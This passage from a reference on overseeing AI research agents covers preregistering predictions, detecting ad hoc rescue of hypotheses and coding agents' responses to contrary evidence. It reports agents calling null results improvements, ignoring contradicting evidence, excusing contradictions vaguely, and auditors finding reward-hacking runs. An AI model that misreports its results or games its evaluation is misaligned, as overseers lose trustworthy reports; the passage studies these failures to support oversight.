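A reader can apply several of these criteria only if the agent wrote down its claim, plan and prediction before seeing the result. Some agents do this unprompted, but others seldom state a hypothesis before testing it. An overseer can have the scaffold refuse to start an experiment until the agent has recorded all three. Researchers call recording them in advance *preregistration*, and many psychologists adopted it in the 2010s to stop themselves choosing hypotheses and analyses after seeing the data.

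### What the agent writes down

The entry states the core hypothesis, the auxiliary assumptions, the predicted result and the result that would make the agent give the hypothesis up. If a contrary result arrives and the agent wants to keep the hypothesis, it writes a second entry for the patch. This must predict something the agent has not yet observed, and the agent then has to run the test. The chemistry agent could have filled in its two entries like this:

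| | Before the experiment | After the contrary result |
|---|---|---|
| Core hypothesis | The compound is the isopropyl ester | Unchanged |
| Auxiliary assumptions | The simulator counts hydrogens correctly; the spectrum came from the sample; the agent read the peaks correctly | The simulator miscounts the methyl hydrogens of isopropyl groups; the other two are unchanged |
| Prediction | The measured spectrum has a six-hydrogen signal between 1.3 and 1.6 parts per million | A simulation of isopropyl benzoate, a known compound, gives the wrong number of methyl hydrogens |
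| Result that ends it | A signal there for three hydrogens | The simulation gives six |

Duhem showed that no result forces anyone to give up the core hypothesis. The last row therefore commits the agent to not blaming certain trusted assumptions later. If the simulator had counted six hydrogens in isopropyl benzoate, the patch would have failed, and the missing hydrogens would again have been evidence against the ester.

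The test needs results the agent had not seen when it wrote the patch. If the agent cannot run another experiment, the overseer has to hold back some of the existing data. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this without wasting data, called Lock Before Reveal. The data arrive in batches, and the agent commits to its analysis of each batch before seeing the outcomes. Those outcomes can influence only the analysis of later batches.

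In a test of the rule, eleven language models analyzed experiments in which the treatment had no effect, and each had ten rounds to revise its analysis. Models that saw all the outcomes throughout reported an effect in 11.1% of experiments, against a nominal rate of 5%. Under the rule they did so in 6.8%, close to the 7.5% for the analyses they chose before seeing any results. The rule therefore removed the false positives that came from searching through analyses, but not whatever kept the first analyses above 5%. An agent could test a patch the same way, on the next batch of data.

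An agent that can dismiss a run as faulty can repeat an experiment until the result supports its hypothesis, so reruns need their own rule. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), a benchmark study, allows a rerun only if the infrastructure failed before the agent completed an answer, not because the answer was wrong. An overseer can apply the same rule to an agent's own experiments.

### How psychologists tested an excuse

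In 2015 the Reproducibility Project: Psychology reported its attempts to repeat 100 published studies. In 11 cases the replicators did not resolve the original authors' concerns about the new design, and only one of those replications succeeded. Critics later cited the unresolved concerns as a likely reason for the failures. The core hypothesis here was that the original effects were real, and the patch was that the replications had used poor protocols.

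If the patch was right, better protocols should have produced larger effects. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur et al., 2020) tested this on ten of the 11 studies. For each one, several laboratories ran both the 2015 protocol and a revised version. Experts reviewed the revised protocols before anyone collected data, and the original authors took part if they were available and willing. For one study, the 2015 team had recruited online workers. The original authors worried that these workers would be distracted and would not relate to the scenarios, so the revised version used undergraduates at elite universities, as the original study had.

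Repeating the old protocol made the outcome easier to interpret. Success with both versions would have suggested that the 2015 samples were too small, while success with only the revised version would have supported the critics. The project had 13,955 participants at 59 sites. The median sample per study was about 1,280, compared with 76 in the originals.

The original studies had a median effect size of r = .37, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median in the replications was .04 with the old protocols and .05 with the revised ones. Ebersole and colleagues estimated the average improvement at .002 or .014, depending on the analysis, and neither estimate was significantly different from zero. Two of the ten revised protocols gave a significant effect, and none of the old ones did. But those two effects were 76% and 67% smaller than the originals, and the revised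 protocol did significantly better than the old one in only one of the two cases, which could be chance across ten studies.

The patch therefore failed, even on studies chosen because their replications were among the most likely to have had design faults. Someone could still blame a factor that no reviewer thought of, but that would be a new patch and would need its own prediction. Expert opinion would have been a poor substitute for the test, because the bets that 31 researchers placed on the outcomes beforehand had almost no correlation with the results (r = .07).

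### A laboratory run by agents

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics laboratory in which agents followed much the same procedure. The agents studied diamond defects whose quantum spins respond to microwave pulses. They derived a law stating that L² + 1 calibration measurements (ten when L is three) are necessary and sufficient to predict the average response to any sequence of up to L pulses that differ only in phase.

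The agent acting as principal investigator rejected the first design for an experiment, because ordinary interpolation between the calibration points would have predicted the same results as the law. In the second design, the law predicted a definite contrast between four withheld measurements, while two interpolation methods predicted a contrast of zero. The agent then fixed the rules for classifying the outcome as supporting, contradicting or inconclusive. Any run that failed a control would be inconclusive.

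The first run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed two controls, which tested whether shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount left the signal unchanged. The principal investigator ruled the run inconclusive. Another agent, the experimentalist, traced the problem to drift in the signal, which had risen 7.6% over the morning and jumped another 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. Two programs had alternated every ten minutes, so measurements that should have matched were taken at different times.

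The drift explanation implied that the controls would pass if the apparatus alternated quickly enough. A pilot run with 30-second turns still failed, but a second that alternated within a single program passed. The agents then collected six hours of new data under the original criteria, and the run passed every check. The measured contrast was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a count per shot, compared with a prediction of 39.7 ± 1.3.

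The agents could have gone on adjusting the apparatus until the controls passed, so it matters that they kept the verdict on the first run and did not use the pilot data as evidence. We learn less from this case about how they would treat an unfavourable result, since the first run had agreed with their law. An agent has more reason to be lenient with a patch that saves its hypothesis than with one that casts doubt on a favourable result.

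### POPPER and e-values

The more predictions an agent tests, the more likely it is that one will succeed by chance. An earlier system, POPPER (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*), accounts for this. It splits the work between two agents. A design agent proposes a measurable prediction that should hold if the hypothesis is true. It sees the available data's column names but not the data themselves. An execution agent runs the test and returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the *null hypothesis* of no effect were true.

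POPPER converts each p-value into an *e-value*:

e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1.

If the null hypothesis is true and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average e-value is the integral of κp^(κ−1) from 0 to 1, which is 1. An e-value thus works like the payout on a fair one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. POPPER multiplies the e-values together, as if a gambler staked all the winnings on each new bet. A series of fair bets turns one dollar into 1/α dollars or more with probability at most α, even if the gambler can stop at any time. With α set at 0.1, POPPER accepts a hypothesis once the product reaches 10, which should happen for at most one false hypothesis in ten.

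One published example is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a protein immune cells use for signalling. Its totals fit the formula if κ is ½ and the test that failed to run counts as p = 1.

| Test | p | e | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between the proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Related activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Genetic variants that affect ZAP70's activity | Did not run | 0.5 | 1.3 |
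| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

Huang and colleagues measured the error rate on data they had shuffled to remove any real relationship. POPPER wrongly accepted 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of hypotheses on three benchmarks, close to or below the 10% limit. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, wrongly accepted 17% to 31%. POPPER accepted 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses.

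The guarantee holds only if the tests are relevant and the p-values are correct. POPPER uses a separate model call to discard tests that aren't relevant enough to the hypothesis, and without it the error rates were 13%, 34% and 30%. When Claude Haiku 3.5 was the base model, the error rate reached 78% on one benchmark. Misread p-values were the most common cause of failure, at 36%. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which trains an agent for hypothesis testing, also warns that agents can run technically valid analyses and still make false discoveries through poor statistical choices.

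POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis rather than the hypothesis the agent favours. With κ at ½, an e-value can never fall below 0.5, so even a completely failed prediction only halves the running product. In the ZAP70 example, the first test found nothing, but POPPER still accepted the hypothesis three rounds later. The combined result is sound evidence against "no relationship", but the procedure never requires anyone to explain the failed prediction.

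An overseer can avoid this problem by treating the patch as the hypothesis and the old auxiliary assumption as the null. The chemistry agent would then have had to gather enough evidence against the assumption that the simulator counts hydrogens correctly before blaming the simulator. If an agent tries many patches, some will still pass by chance. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses e-values to limit the proportion of false discoveries across many hypotheses.

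### Keeping a register of hypotheses

POPPER tests a hypothesis it is given but does not track how an agent changes its hypotheses during a run. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) introduced the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which tracks these changes. The agent enters each hypothesis in a register with a predicted observation and a probability that the hypothesis is true. Each hypothesis is marked as proposed, under test, supported, refuted or dormant. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence. The software accepts "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or more and "refuted" only at 0.2 or less. If the agent cannot test a hypothesis further, it can mark it as dormant but has to give a reason. Nobody can overwrite earlier entries.

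Takahara and Mizoguchi asked agents to work out which crystal structures a fixed simulation model favors for families of compounds, and why. For one family, they ran their protocol and an ordinary planning agent three times each, both with GPT-5.5 as the base model. 83% of the planning agent's steps were tests, and it never recorded a change of belief. Under the protocol, a belief update followed evidence 78% of the time, and a verdict followed a belief update 40% of the time. Part of this difference comes from how they counted belief updates. Attaching evidence with the protocol's tool counted as an update whenever the probability changed, and the planning agent had no such tool.

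The rates for revised hypotheses matter more for detecting rescues. Under the protocol, the agent's next step was a test after 85% of new hypotheses but only 65% of revised ones. It may have tested some of the others later, but an overseer would want the rate for revised hypotheses to be at least as high as the rate for new ones. In one run where the agent did test its revision, it had first explained a pattern by the electronic structure of the metal atoms, and the evidence lowered the probability of that hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.14. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, tested it, and refuted it when the probability fell to 0.18.

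Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported, and none ended below 0.5. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that either the agent gave high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it did not test those hypotheses severely enough. The starting probabilities are a reason to take the second explanation seriously. New hypotheses started at 0.35 on average, refinements of earlier ones at 0.70 and merged hypotheses at 0.81. The average merged hypothesis already met the threshold for "supported" when the agent proposed it. A stricter protocol would start every revision at a neutral probability, or require new evidence before any verdict.

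The protocol also relies on the agent to certify its own evidence, and Takahara and Mizoguchi leave an independent auditor to future work. Less capable models did not always use the register. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached the results to any hypothesis.

### The audited tree

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) presents a related system, EpiCompass, which arranges hypotheses in a tree and attaches each revision to the hypothesis it came from. In the paper's experiments, each hypothesis is a formula that software can run, such as an altered law of gravitation, so the system can check it against every past experiment and mark each result as support, conflict or neutral. The link between a hypothesis and its revision lists the conflicts the revision resolves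 and the results it no longer explains, which exposes patches that explain one result but lose the explanation of others.

When an agent first submits an answer, the system shows it the whole tree and lets it revise, run more experiments or resubmit. On a benchmark of altered physical laws, the proportion of runs in which the agent recognised a conflict but failed to revise its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%, and the proportion of correct laws rose from 46.6% to 60.9%. Belief tracking accounted for only part of that gain. Yu and colleagues removed the components one after another. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points when they removed the belief updates, and by another 6.8 points when they removed the last component, the comparison of several candidate hypotheses at each step.

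The tree can reward ad hoc rescue because it scores a new hypothesis on experiments the agent has already run. A revision written to fit those results therefore gets credit for fitting them, which Worrall's rule against using a fact twice forbids. The system gives some protection by telling the model to prefer simpler formulas when the fit is similar. An overseer could prevent the double use by scoring each revision only on experiments the agent ran after writing it.

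### Who predicts, who tests and who judges

The agent that favours a hypothesis should write the prediction, because the prediction is meant to commit that agent, but it should not have the final say on whether the prediction is good enough. A second agent can reject a vague prediction, as the principal investigator in the diamond laboratory rejected a design that could not distinguish the law from interpolation. The second agent can also derive the prediction independently, which is useful because models have trouble working out what a hypothesis implies. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* argues that agents should "actively search for the ways in which the claim can fail", and a second agent assigned only to that search has less reason to protect the claim.

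Whoever judges the result should not know which answer the first agent favors. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) shows that one added sentence can sway a verdict. The agents received simulated monthly investment returns and eight possible predictors, and had to say whether a forecasting model would beat a simple average. Liu gave them the same data with different instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 answered yes in 61% of cases when the added sentence said that earlier research had found a real signal, and in 32% when it said that success was very unlikely. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 59% and 19%. Verdicts could well shift in a similar way if the judge is told that a colleague believes the hypothesis.

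The systems vary in how far they separate these roles. POPPER's design agent cannot see the data, so it cannot choose a test it knows will succeed. In EpiCompass, the model that proposes hypotheses also updates the beliefs about them. The diamond laboratory used different base models for the principal investigator and the experimentalist, and its final reviewers saw only the manuscript. But the raw photon counts stayed on the instrument computer, so the principal investigator had to rely on the experimentalist's reports. Using separate agents offers little protection if the judge sees only what an agent with a stake in the result chose to write. The judge should have the original entry and the raw output, and labels that reveal the favoured outcome should be removed where possible.

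### How the procedure can fail

#### Vague predictions

An agent can satisfy the rule with a vague prediction such as "the method should improve results", so the overseer should require numbers. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of fast decision-making programs, set numerical thresholds for failure, partial success and strong success before each experiment. The new program would count as a failure if the lower confidence bound on its advantage over the old one was zero or less. The researchers also stored a cryptographic hash of the text so that anyone could detect a later change.

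A clear prediction also makes failure easy to recognize. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) predicted that its agents would reach a second level of depth in explaining data on orbits. The agents found the inverse-square law of force but missed a further correction, and the paper reports the prediction as failed. Its patch is that passively observed orbits do not reveal the correction. Letting agents choose their own experiments would test this patch, and the researchers built a set of tasks for doing so.

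#### Predictions already known to hold

A precise prediction gives a hypothesis little support if everyone expects it to come true anyway. The first design in the diamond laboratory had this fault, and a prediction of a published result may have it too, because the base model may know the result from training. In *rTaste* (2026), a test of research judgement, agents commit to five experiments and then state the probability of a specified outcome for each one before the runs. An overseer who asks for the same figure can see when an agent has picked a safe test. An agent could understate the probability to make a safe prediction look bold, so it helps to ask another model that has not seen the hypothesis. If that model gives the outcome a 95% chance, getting that outcome would add little support for the hypothesis.

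An agent could also run a small version of the experiment first and register the result as its prediction. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a template for people who study agents, asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests for a similar reason. An overseer can check a research agent's execution record for such runs, provided that every tool call passes through the scaffold.

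#### Rules that are too strict

Liu's results also show that a strict criterion can make agents miss real signals. When the data contained no signal, four agents claimed they could beat the average in 16% to 44% of samples, while a conventional statistical test found a predictor in 8%. Liu then told three of the agents to say yes only if they would reject chance at the 5% level after accounting for every model they had tried. False claims fell to between 0% and 3%, but Opus 5.5 found a weak real signal in 45% of samples instead of 74%, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 6% instead of 59%.

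A poor test can do similar damage. Yu and colleagues adapted POPPER to test an agent's answer before submission. On a chemistry benchmark, this raised accuracy from 64.2% to 75.3% with one base model but lowered it from 87.7% to 70.4% with another, possibly because agents abandoned correct answers after badly designed tests. An overseer should therefore check a test on a case with a known answer before using it to reject a hypothesis.

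#### Patches that the budget cannot cover

Testing some patches takes more time, money or equipment than the agent has left. The overseer can reduce this problem by reserving part of the budget for testing patches, so that an agent cannot avoid a test by spending everything before it looks for contrary evidence. The agent can also look for a consequence of the patch that is easier to test, as physicists did when they tested the neutrino hypothesis by measuring electron energies in beta decay, long before anyone could detect a neutrino.

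If no test is possible with the available resources, the agent should report the hypothesis as unresolved and state the contrary result and the untested patch next to its main claim. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol has a dormant state for such hypotheses, but an agent could also use it to avoid declaring a hypothesis refuted. An overseer can look for this by counting how many hypotheses in the register went dormant right after a contrary result, and how many of those the agent still had the resources to test.

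## Coding how an agent responds to contrary evidence

Most execution records come from agents that never had to register a prediction. To find rescues in such a record, a reader has to locate each result that went against the agent's hypothesis and then classify what the agent did next. In the chemistry log, the contradiction is easy to find because the agent acknowledged it. Other agents call a failure a success or don't mention it. The reader therefore has to work out what the core hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions implied for each experiment, and compare that with the raw output instead of relying on the agent's comment.

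### Responses to anomalous data

Psychologists faced the same classification problem with people. In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) collected examples of scientists, other adults and schoolchildren encountering data that their theory could not explain. They sorted the reactions into seven types by whether the person accepts the data as valid, explains the data (or why they are wrong), and changes the theory. The last column of the table shows how the definition of ad hoc rescue applies to each type.

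| Response | Accepts the data? | Explains? | Changes the theory? | Can it be ad hoc rescue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | No | No | No. There is no patch, so this is evidence non-uptake |
| Reject | No | Yes | No | Yes, if nothing else supports the alleged error |
| Exclude | Yes, or undecided | No | No | Yes, because it narrows the claim |
| Hold in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | No, as long as the agent reports the problem as open |
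| Reinterpret | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Make a peripheral change | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Change theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No. The agent has given up the core hypothesis |

After testing the taxonomy in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, Chinn and Brewer (1998) added an eighth response, which is to profess uncertainty about whether the data are valid. An agent that does this and leaves the question open has not rescued its hypothesis. If it professes uncertainty but then proceeds as though the data were wrong, a reader should code the response as rejection.

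Chinn and Brewer classify rejection and reinterpretation as responses that leave the theory unchanged. By Duhem's argument, both still change an auxiliary assumption. Someone who rejects a measurement gives up the assumption that the instrument worked. The changed assumption is harder to see when someone reinterprets a measurement. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and colleagues reported unusually high levels of iridium in the clay that marks the end of the Cretaceous period, and argued that a meteor or comet had brought it. Some opponents accepted the measurement but said that the iridium had seeped down from the limestone above, so they gave up the assumption that it had arrived with the clay.

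That patch gave geologists something to check, since similar limestone elsewhere should have left similar deposits. A philosopher who looked through Galileo's telescope made a peripheral change that nobody with a telescope could check. He admitted that he saw mountains on the Moon, but said they lay inside a perfectly transparent crystal sphere, so the Moon was still perfectly round. A reader can use the type of response to find possible patches, but still has to judge each one.

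Rejecting contrary evidence is often reasonable. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller, who estimated that a scientist who automatically dismissed every claim of a great new discovery would be right 95% of the time. The reason for the rejection matters more than the rejection itself. In a study by Pickering and Monts, chemistry undergraduates obtained correct data that contradicted their beliefs, and 45% of them said the data were wrong. Of those, 53% named a specific fault in the method, while 47% gave a vague explanation or just asserted that there had been an error. The chemistry agent's remark that simulations can have errors is also a vague explanation.

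People also apply such doubts unevenly. Michael Gorman told participants in a rule-finding task that there was a 20% chance that contradictory results were in error, and they often rejected the results that went against their rule. A reader can check an agent's record for a similar imbalance. If the agent dismisses one result because the simulator is unreliable, it should also doubt the simulations that agreed with its hypothesis.

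Better data do not necessarily prevent rejection. *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) reports an experiment in which 64 undergraduates read evidence against the theory that a meteor caused the Cretaceous extinctions. Some read about a single study with few details, while others read a version written to answer every objection earlier participants had raised, with two independent methods that gave the same answer. Average belief in the data was almost the same in both groups (5.4 and 5.6 out of 10). Of the 16 students who rejected the stronger evidence, seven attacked only one of the two lines of evidence. A coder should therefore note which contrary results an excuse covers. In the chemistry log, blaming the simulator does not explain the four-line signal, which was in the measured spectrum.

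Holding a contrary result in abeyance can be the right response. *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data* (Chinn and Brewer, 1992) reports that André-Marie Ampère set aside an anomalous result from his own experiment for more than two years, until he found a change to his theory that accounted for it. An agent can also set a result aside, but if its final report doesn't mention the result, the response counts as ignoring rather than abeyance.

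### Turning records into graphs

Ríos-García and colleagues wanted to code hundreds of records, more than a person could easily code by hand, so they had a language model convert each record into a graph and wrote a program to search the graphs for patterns. The records came from a larger study of more than 25,000 runs in eight domains, from molecular simulation to identifying metal ions in solution. The study used two scaffolds and three base models that newer ones have since replaced: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B.

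The conversion has two stages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries out both. It first reads the record in overlapping windows of 20 messages and labels each step. The main labels are hypothesis, test, evidence, judgment (an interpretation of a result), commitment (settling on an answer without full support) and final answer. Every tool output counts as evidence. In the second stage, the model links the labelled steps with six kinds of arrow:

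- *tests*, from a hypothesis or judgment to the test it led to
- *observes*, from a test to its result
- *informs*, from evidence or a judgment to whatever the agent based on it
- *contradicts*, from evidence or a judgment to a hypothesis
- *competes with*, between two hypotheses that the agent is comparing
- *updates to*, from a hypothesis to its revised version

Each label and arrow needs a supporting quotation. A program checks that each quotation occurs in the record and flags those that don't, but it keeps their labels and arrows. It flagged more than 20,000 quotations.

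In the chemistry log, the simulation is a test and the six-hydrogen signal is the evidence it produced. That evidence informs the judgment "So this isn't isopropyl ester," which has a *contradicts* arrow to the isopropyl ester hypothesis. The hypothesis has no outgoing *updates to* arrow, and the agent later commits to it. The program labels this pattern "contradiction without repair", one of several relevant to rescue. The percentages are the share of each model's records that contain the pattern.

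| Pattern | What the program looks for | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence non-uptake | A result that no later step uses | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Contradiction without repair | A contradicted hypothesis with no revision and no rival | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Refutation-driven revision | Evidence that leads to a revised hypothesis | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Stalled revision | A revised hypothesis that the agent never tests | 19% | 8% | 10% |
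| Fixed-hypothesis test tuning | Repeated changes to the tests while the hypothesis stays the same | 13% | 17% | 4% |

A patch can change which pattern a record falls under. Suppose the chemistry agent had written, "The compound is the isopropyl ester, and the simulator miscounts methyl hydrogens." The annotating model could have treated this as a revised hypothesis and drawn an *updates to* arrow. The contradiction would then have counted as repaired, and the record could have shown refutation-driven revision, which the study classes as productive. Only the "stalled revision" pattern would have shown that a test was missing.

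The fifth pattern is ambiguous in another way. The paper calls it ad hoc rescue in the text but lists it among the productive patterns in its table. The graph alone can't show which classification is right. The agents in the diamond laboratory also kept their law fixed while they adjusted the apparatus, but they had traced the failed controls to drift.

#### How well the annotation held up

Three experts checked the annotations of 25 records. On average, they agreed with 95.7% of the model's labels and arrows, and pairs of experts agreed with each other on 92.6%. However, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.067, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was low because the experts approved nearly everything. Two reviewers who each approved 95.7% of items at random would agree on 0.957² + 0.043², or about 92%, of them.

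Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%, which gives 0.853. This value means that disagreements were rare, but it does not show that the experts would pick out the same labels as wrong. A detector depends on that agreement when an agent's wording is unclear.

A high approval rate is also weak evidence that the model included every arrow it should have. Evidence non-uptake is defined by a missing arrow, and the model was instructed to omit any arrow it was unsure of. The program could therefore count a result as unused even though the agent had relied on it.

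### What the graphs showed

Evidence non-uptake appeared in 68% of all annotated records, and refutation-driven revision in 26%. The agent never updated a belief in 71% of records and left at least one stated hypothesis untested in 53%. Convergent evidence, where several independent tests bear on one hypothesis, appeared in 7%.

The 68% is the share of records with at least one unused result of any kind, whether or not that result was contrary evidence. Long records are therefore more likely to count. If each result had a 10% chance of going unused, 41% of records with five results would contain at least one, compared with 88% of records with twenty. This may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to make more tool calls than the others, also had the highest rate. Routine outputs probably raise the rate too, since a message confirming that a file was saved counts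 as evidence. The rate was 82% in tasks that mainly required carrying out a procedure and 60% in those that required forming and testing hypotheses. "Contradiction without repair", at 8% to 24%, is closer to what a rescue detector needs to find.

The paper also gives two different figures for refutation-driven revision by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4% in the introduction to its appendix and 41% in the detailed table. The table is more likely to be right, because its figures for the three models average 25%, close to the overall 26%.

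Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that these habits come from the base model and that changing the scaffold cannot repair them. They base this partly on a statistical model that predicts whether a run will succeed. Reasoning ability, which they estimated from each base model's answers to separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance. The combination of domain and task scope accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. In the abstract, they attribute the 41.4% to the base model's influence on both performance and behaviour, but the statistical model predicts only success. The annotated records all came from one scaffold, so they can't show whether the other would have changed how agents handled evidence. Both scaffolds were simple loops, so the 1.5% is weak evidence about a scaffold that makes an agent register and test its patches.

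A further experiment gives more direct evidence that agents struggle to abandon a wrong approach. The researchers started new runs from partial records of old ones, repeating the earlier tool calls so that the agent resumed from a consistent state. In spectroscopy and ion identification, agents that inherited nearly all of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time, while in a machine-learning task the success rate stayed at 40% or above. Some of the agents identifying ions may have been unable to recover because the old run had used up part of a limited sample. Still, an agent that inherits a wrong hypothesis along with the reasoning for it seems unlikely to reject it.

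### Open-Endedness Bench

A second system, from Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), ties an agent's statements more closely to what the agent ran. An agent can state a claim in prose, but only the result of an executed action can support or refute it. *Open-Endedness Bench* applies this rule to 119 existing runs on 12 tasks, scored without looking at the correct answers or final scores.

A program first converts each log into a standard format and labels its steps. It also writes a file of task rules that the log leaves out. A language model then reads the record five steps at a time and writes "cards". Some cards describe actions:

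- a *check* tests a stated expectation
- a *probe* gathers evidence before the agent commits to a change
- a *commit* carries out the work
- a *revise* changes earlier work after contrary evidence

Other cards describe what the agent stated, such as a belief, a prediction or the withdrawal of an earlier claim. One type, called a *reliance*, records an assumption that the agent builds on without testing it, much like an auxiliary assumption. Every card must quote the record exactly, and this program discards any card whose quotation does not match. The program that Ríos-García and colleagues used did not discard such cards.

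Some questions, such as whether a check tests a particular prediction, need more than one card to answer. For these, the system uses a "jury": it asks the same model one closed question three times and takes the majority answer. A program then assembles the graph and marks each claim as untested, supported or contradicted.

#### The revision score

Most of the benchmark's scores are fractions:

score = opportunities taken / opportunities offered.

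The revision score counts each research idea contradicted by evidence as an opportunity to revise. The agent takes the opportunity if it repairs the idea and a run with the change passes, or if it states a cause for the failure. An agent that only writes "that did not work" and moves on gets no credit. The score excludes engineering failures and any contradiction that the agent traced to a broken run.

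In one run that Shi and colleagues work through, evidence contradicted three ideas and the agent resolved all three. The fraction is 3/3, but the benchmark gives no score to runs with fewer than five opportunities. If evidence had contradicted two more ideas, and the agent had repaired one and dropped the other without explanation, the score would have been 4/5, or 0.8.

The results by model come from PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to improve a small language model. The last column shows the share of claims that the agent stated as a conjecture, question or prediction no later than the first experiment that tested them.

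| Agent's base model | Mean revision score | Runs with a revision score | Claims stated before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 0 of 12 | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.60 | 1 of 10 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.43 | 12 of 12 | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 5 of 12 | 43% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.62 | 8 of 12 | 12% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.67 | 6 of 12 | 41% |

These figures do not support a ranking. When the same judge scored a record twice, the revision score changed by 0.16 on average. Two runs of the same agent on the same task differed by 0.23, almost as much as runs of different models (0.25). The revision score also has no outside check, because nobody has published rulings on revisions to compare it with. The researchers could check their reward-hacking score against rulings by PostTrainBench's auditors, and it flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which the auditors had found cheating.

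The two Claude models almost never wrote down a hypothesis before testing it. Shi and colleagues warn that when a record omits an agent's reasoning, their system cannot tell unwritten reasoning from reasoning that never took place. Revision scores are missing for a similar reason, because a record with few stated ideas has few that evidence could contradict. Claude Opus 5.0 often wrote down predictions in one variant of Jaffe and Sherburn's setup, so the low percentages may reflect what the records contain more than how the models work. Either way, finding no rescues in such a record is very weak evidence that the agent made none.

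#### Improvements that were not real

Shi and colleagues could compare an agent's reading of each experiment with the logged result on two of the benchmarks: a contest to train a small language model faster, and Chip-Bench, which involved improving hardware designs. Of the experiments that agents called improvements, only 16% in the training contest and 29% on Chip-Bench beat the best result so far in the run. Chip-Bench experiments on which the agent gave no verdict did so slightly more often, at 31%. These figures are too harsh if some agents meant that a result improved on the previous version rather than the best one.

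In the training contest, rerunning the same configuration usually changed the result more than switching to a new one did, so agents often mistook noise for progress. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) built on an improvement that was not real. If an agent reads a null result as a success, its record contains no contradiction for a model to label, and neither coding system will check for a patch.

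#### Returning to the same idea

In the same logs, the fourth and later tries of an idea on Chip-Bench made up 36% of experiments but produced only 10% of the real improvement. An early try therefore produced about five times as much improvement as a late one on average. Late tries succeeded about as often as early ones (33% and 28% respectively), but their gains were smaller. In the training contest, few ideas reached a fourth try, and first tries produced 72% of the improvement.

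Diminishing returns like these are normal even for a good idea, so a fourth try is not in itself a sign of rescue, but it is a sensible point to ask the agent for a new reason to continue. On nine of ten tasks, the best run also tested more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. But these tasks score an agent on its best result, so dropping an idea too early does little harm if another one works. An agent that has to decide whether a particular hypothesis is true cannot make up for a wrong rejection by testing something else.

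### How an ad hoc patch can earn full marks

The revision score gives credit for a repair once a run with the change passes, even if nothing else supports the change. The run might have passed by luck, or because the change would have helped any hypothesis. A stated cause also gets credit even if the agent never tests it. If this system scored the chemistry agent's log, it might count the agent's remark about simulation errors as a cause and give it full credit. It might instead treat the simulation as a broken run and leave the contradiction out of the count, and neither outcome would lower the agent's score.

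Shi and colleagues anticipated agents that admit errors in words but change nothing, and they say their design guards against this by requiring changes to the executed work. The option of stating a cause weakens that protection. Another part of the benchmark is more relevant because it measures how many of an agent's reliances a later check tested. But it doesn't single out assumptions the agent introduced to explain a contradiction, and it averages the result with three other measures. The graph already contains the cards needed for a better score. A program could select every reliance, belief or conjecture that first appears after a contradiction and determine whether a later check tested it.

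### A decision procedure

The following procedure is this reference's own synthesis, and nobody has yet measured how reliably people or models can apply it. The first four questions classify the agent's response, much as existing coding systems do. Those systems don't cover the last three questions, which are whether the patch has new content, whether the agent tested that content, and whether theory supports the patch.

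1. Does the raw output contradict what the core hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions implied? Use the agent's own prediction if it wrote one beforehand. Otherwise work one out, and note that it is a reconstruction.
2. Does any later step use the result? If not, code evidence non-uptake.
3. Does the agent still hold the core hypothesis? If not, code a change of theory, and check whether the evidence was strong enough to justify it.
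4. Did the agent change an auxiliary assumption or the scope of its claim? If so, write the patch down in one sentence. If not, code abeyance when the final report presents the contrary result as an open problem, and evidence non-uptake when it leaves the result out.
5. What else does the patch imply that could turn out false? Note whether the agent stated this or the reader supplied it. If there is nothing, go to question 7.
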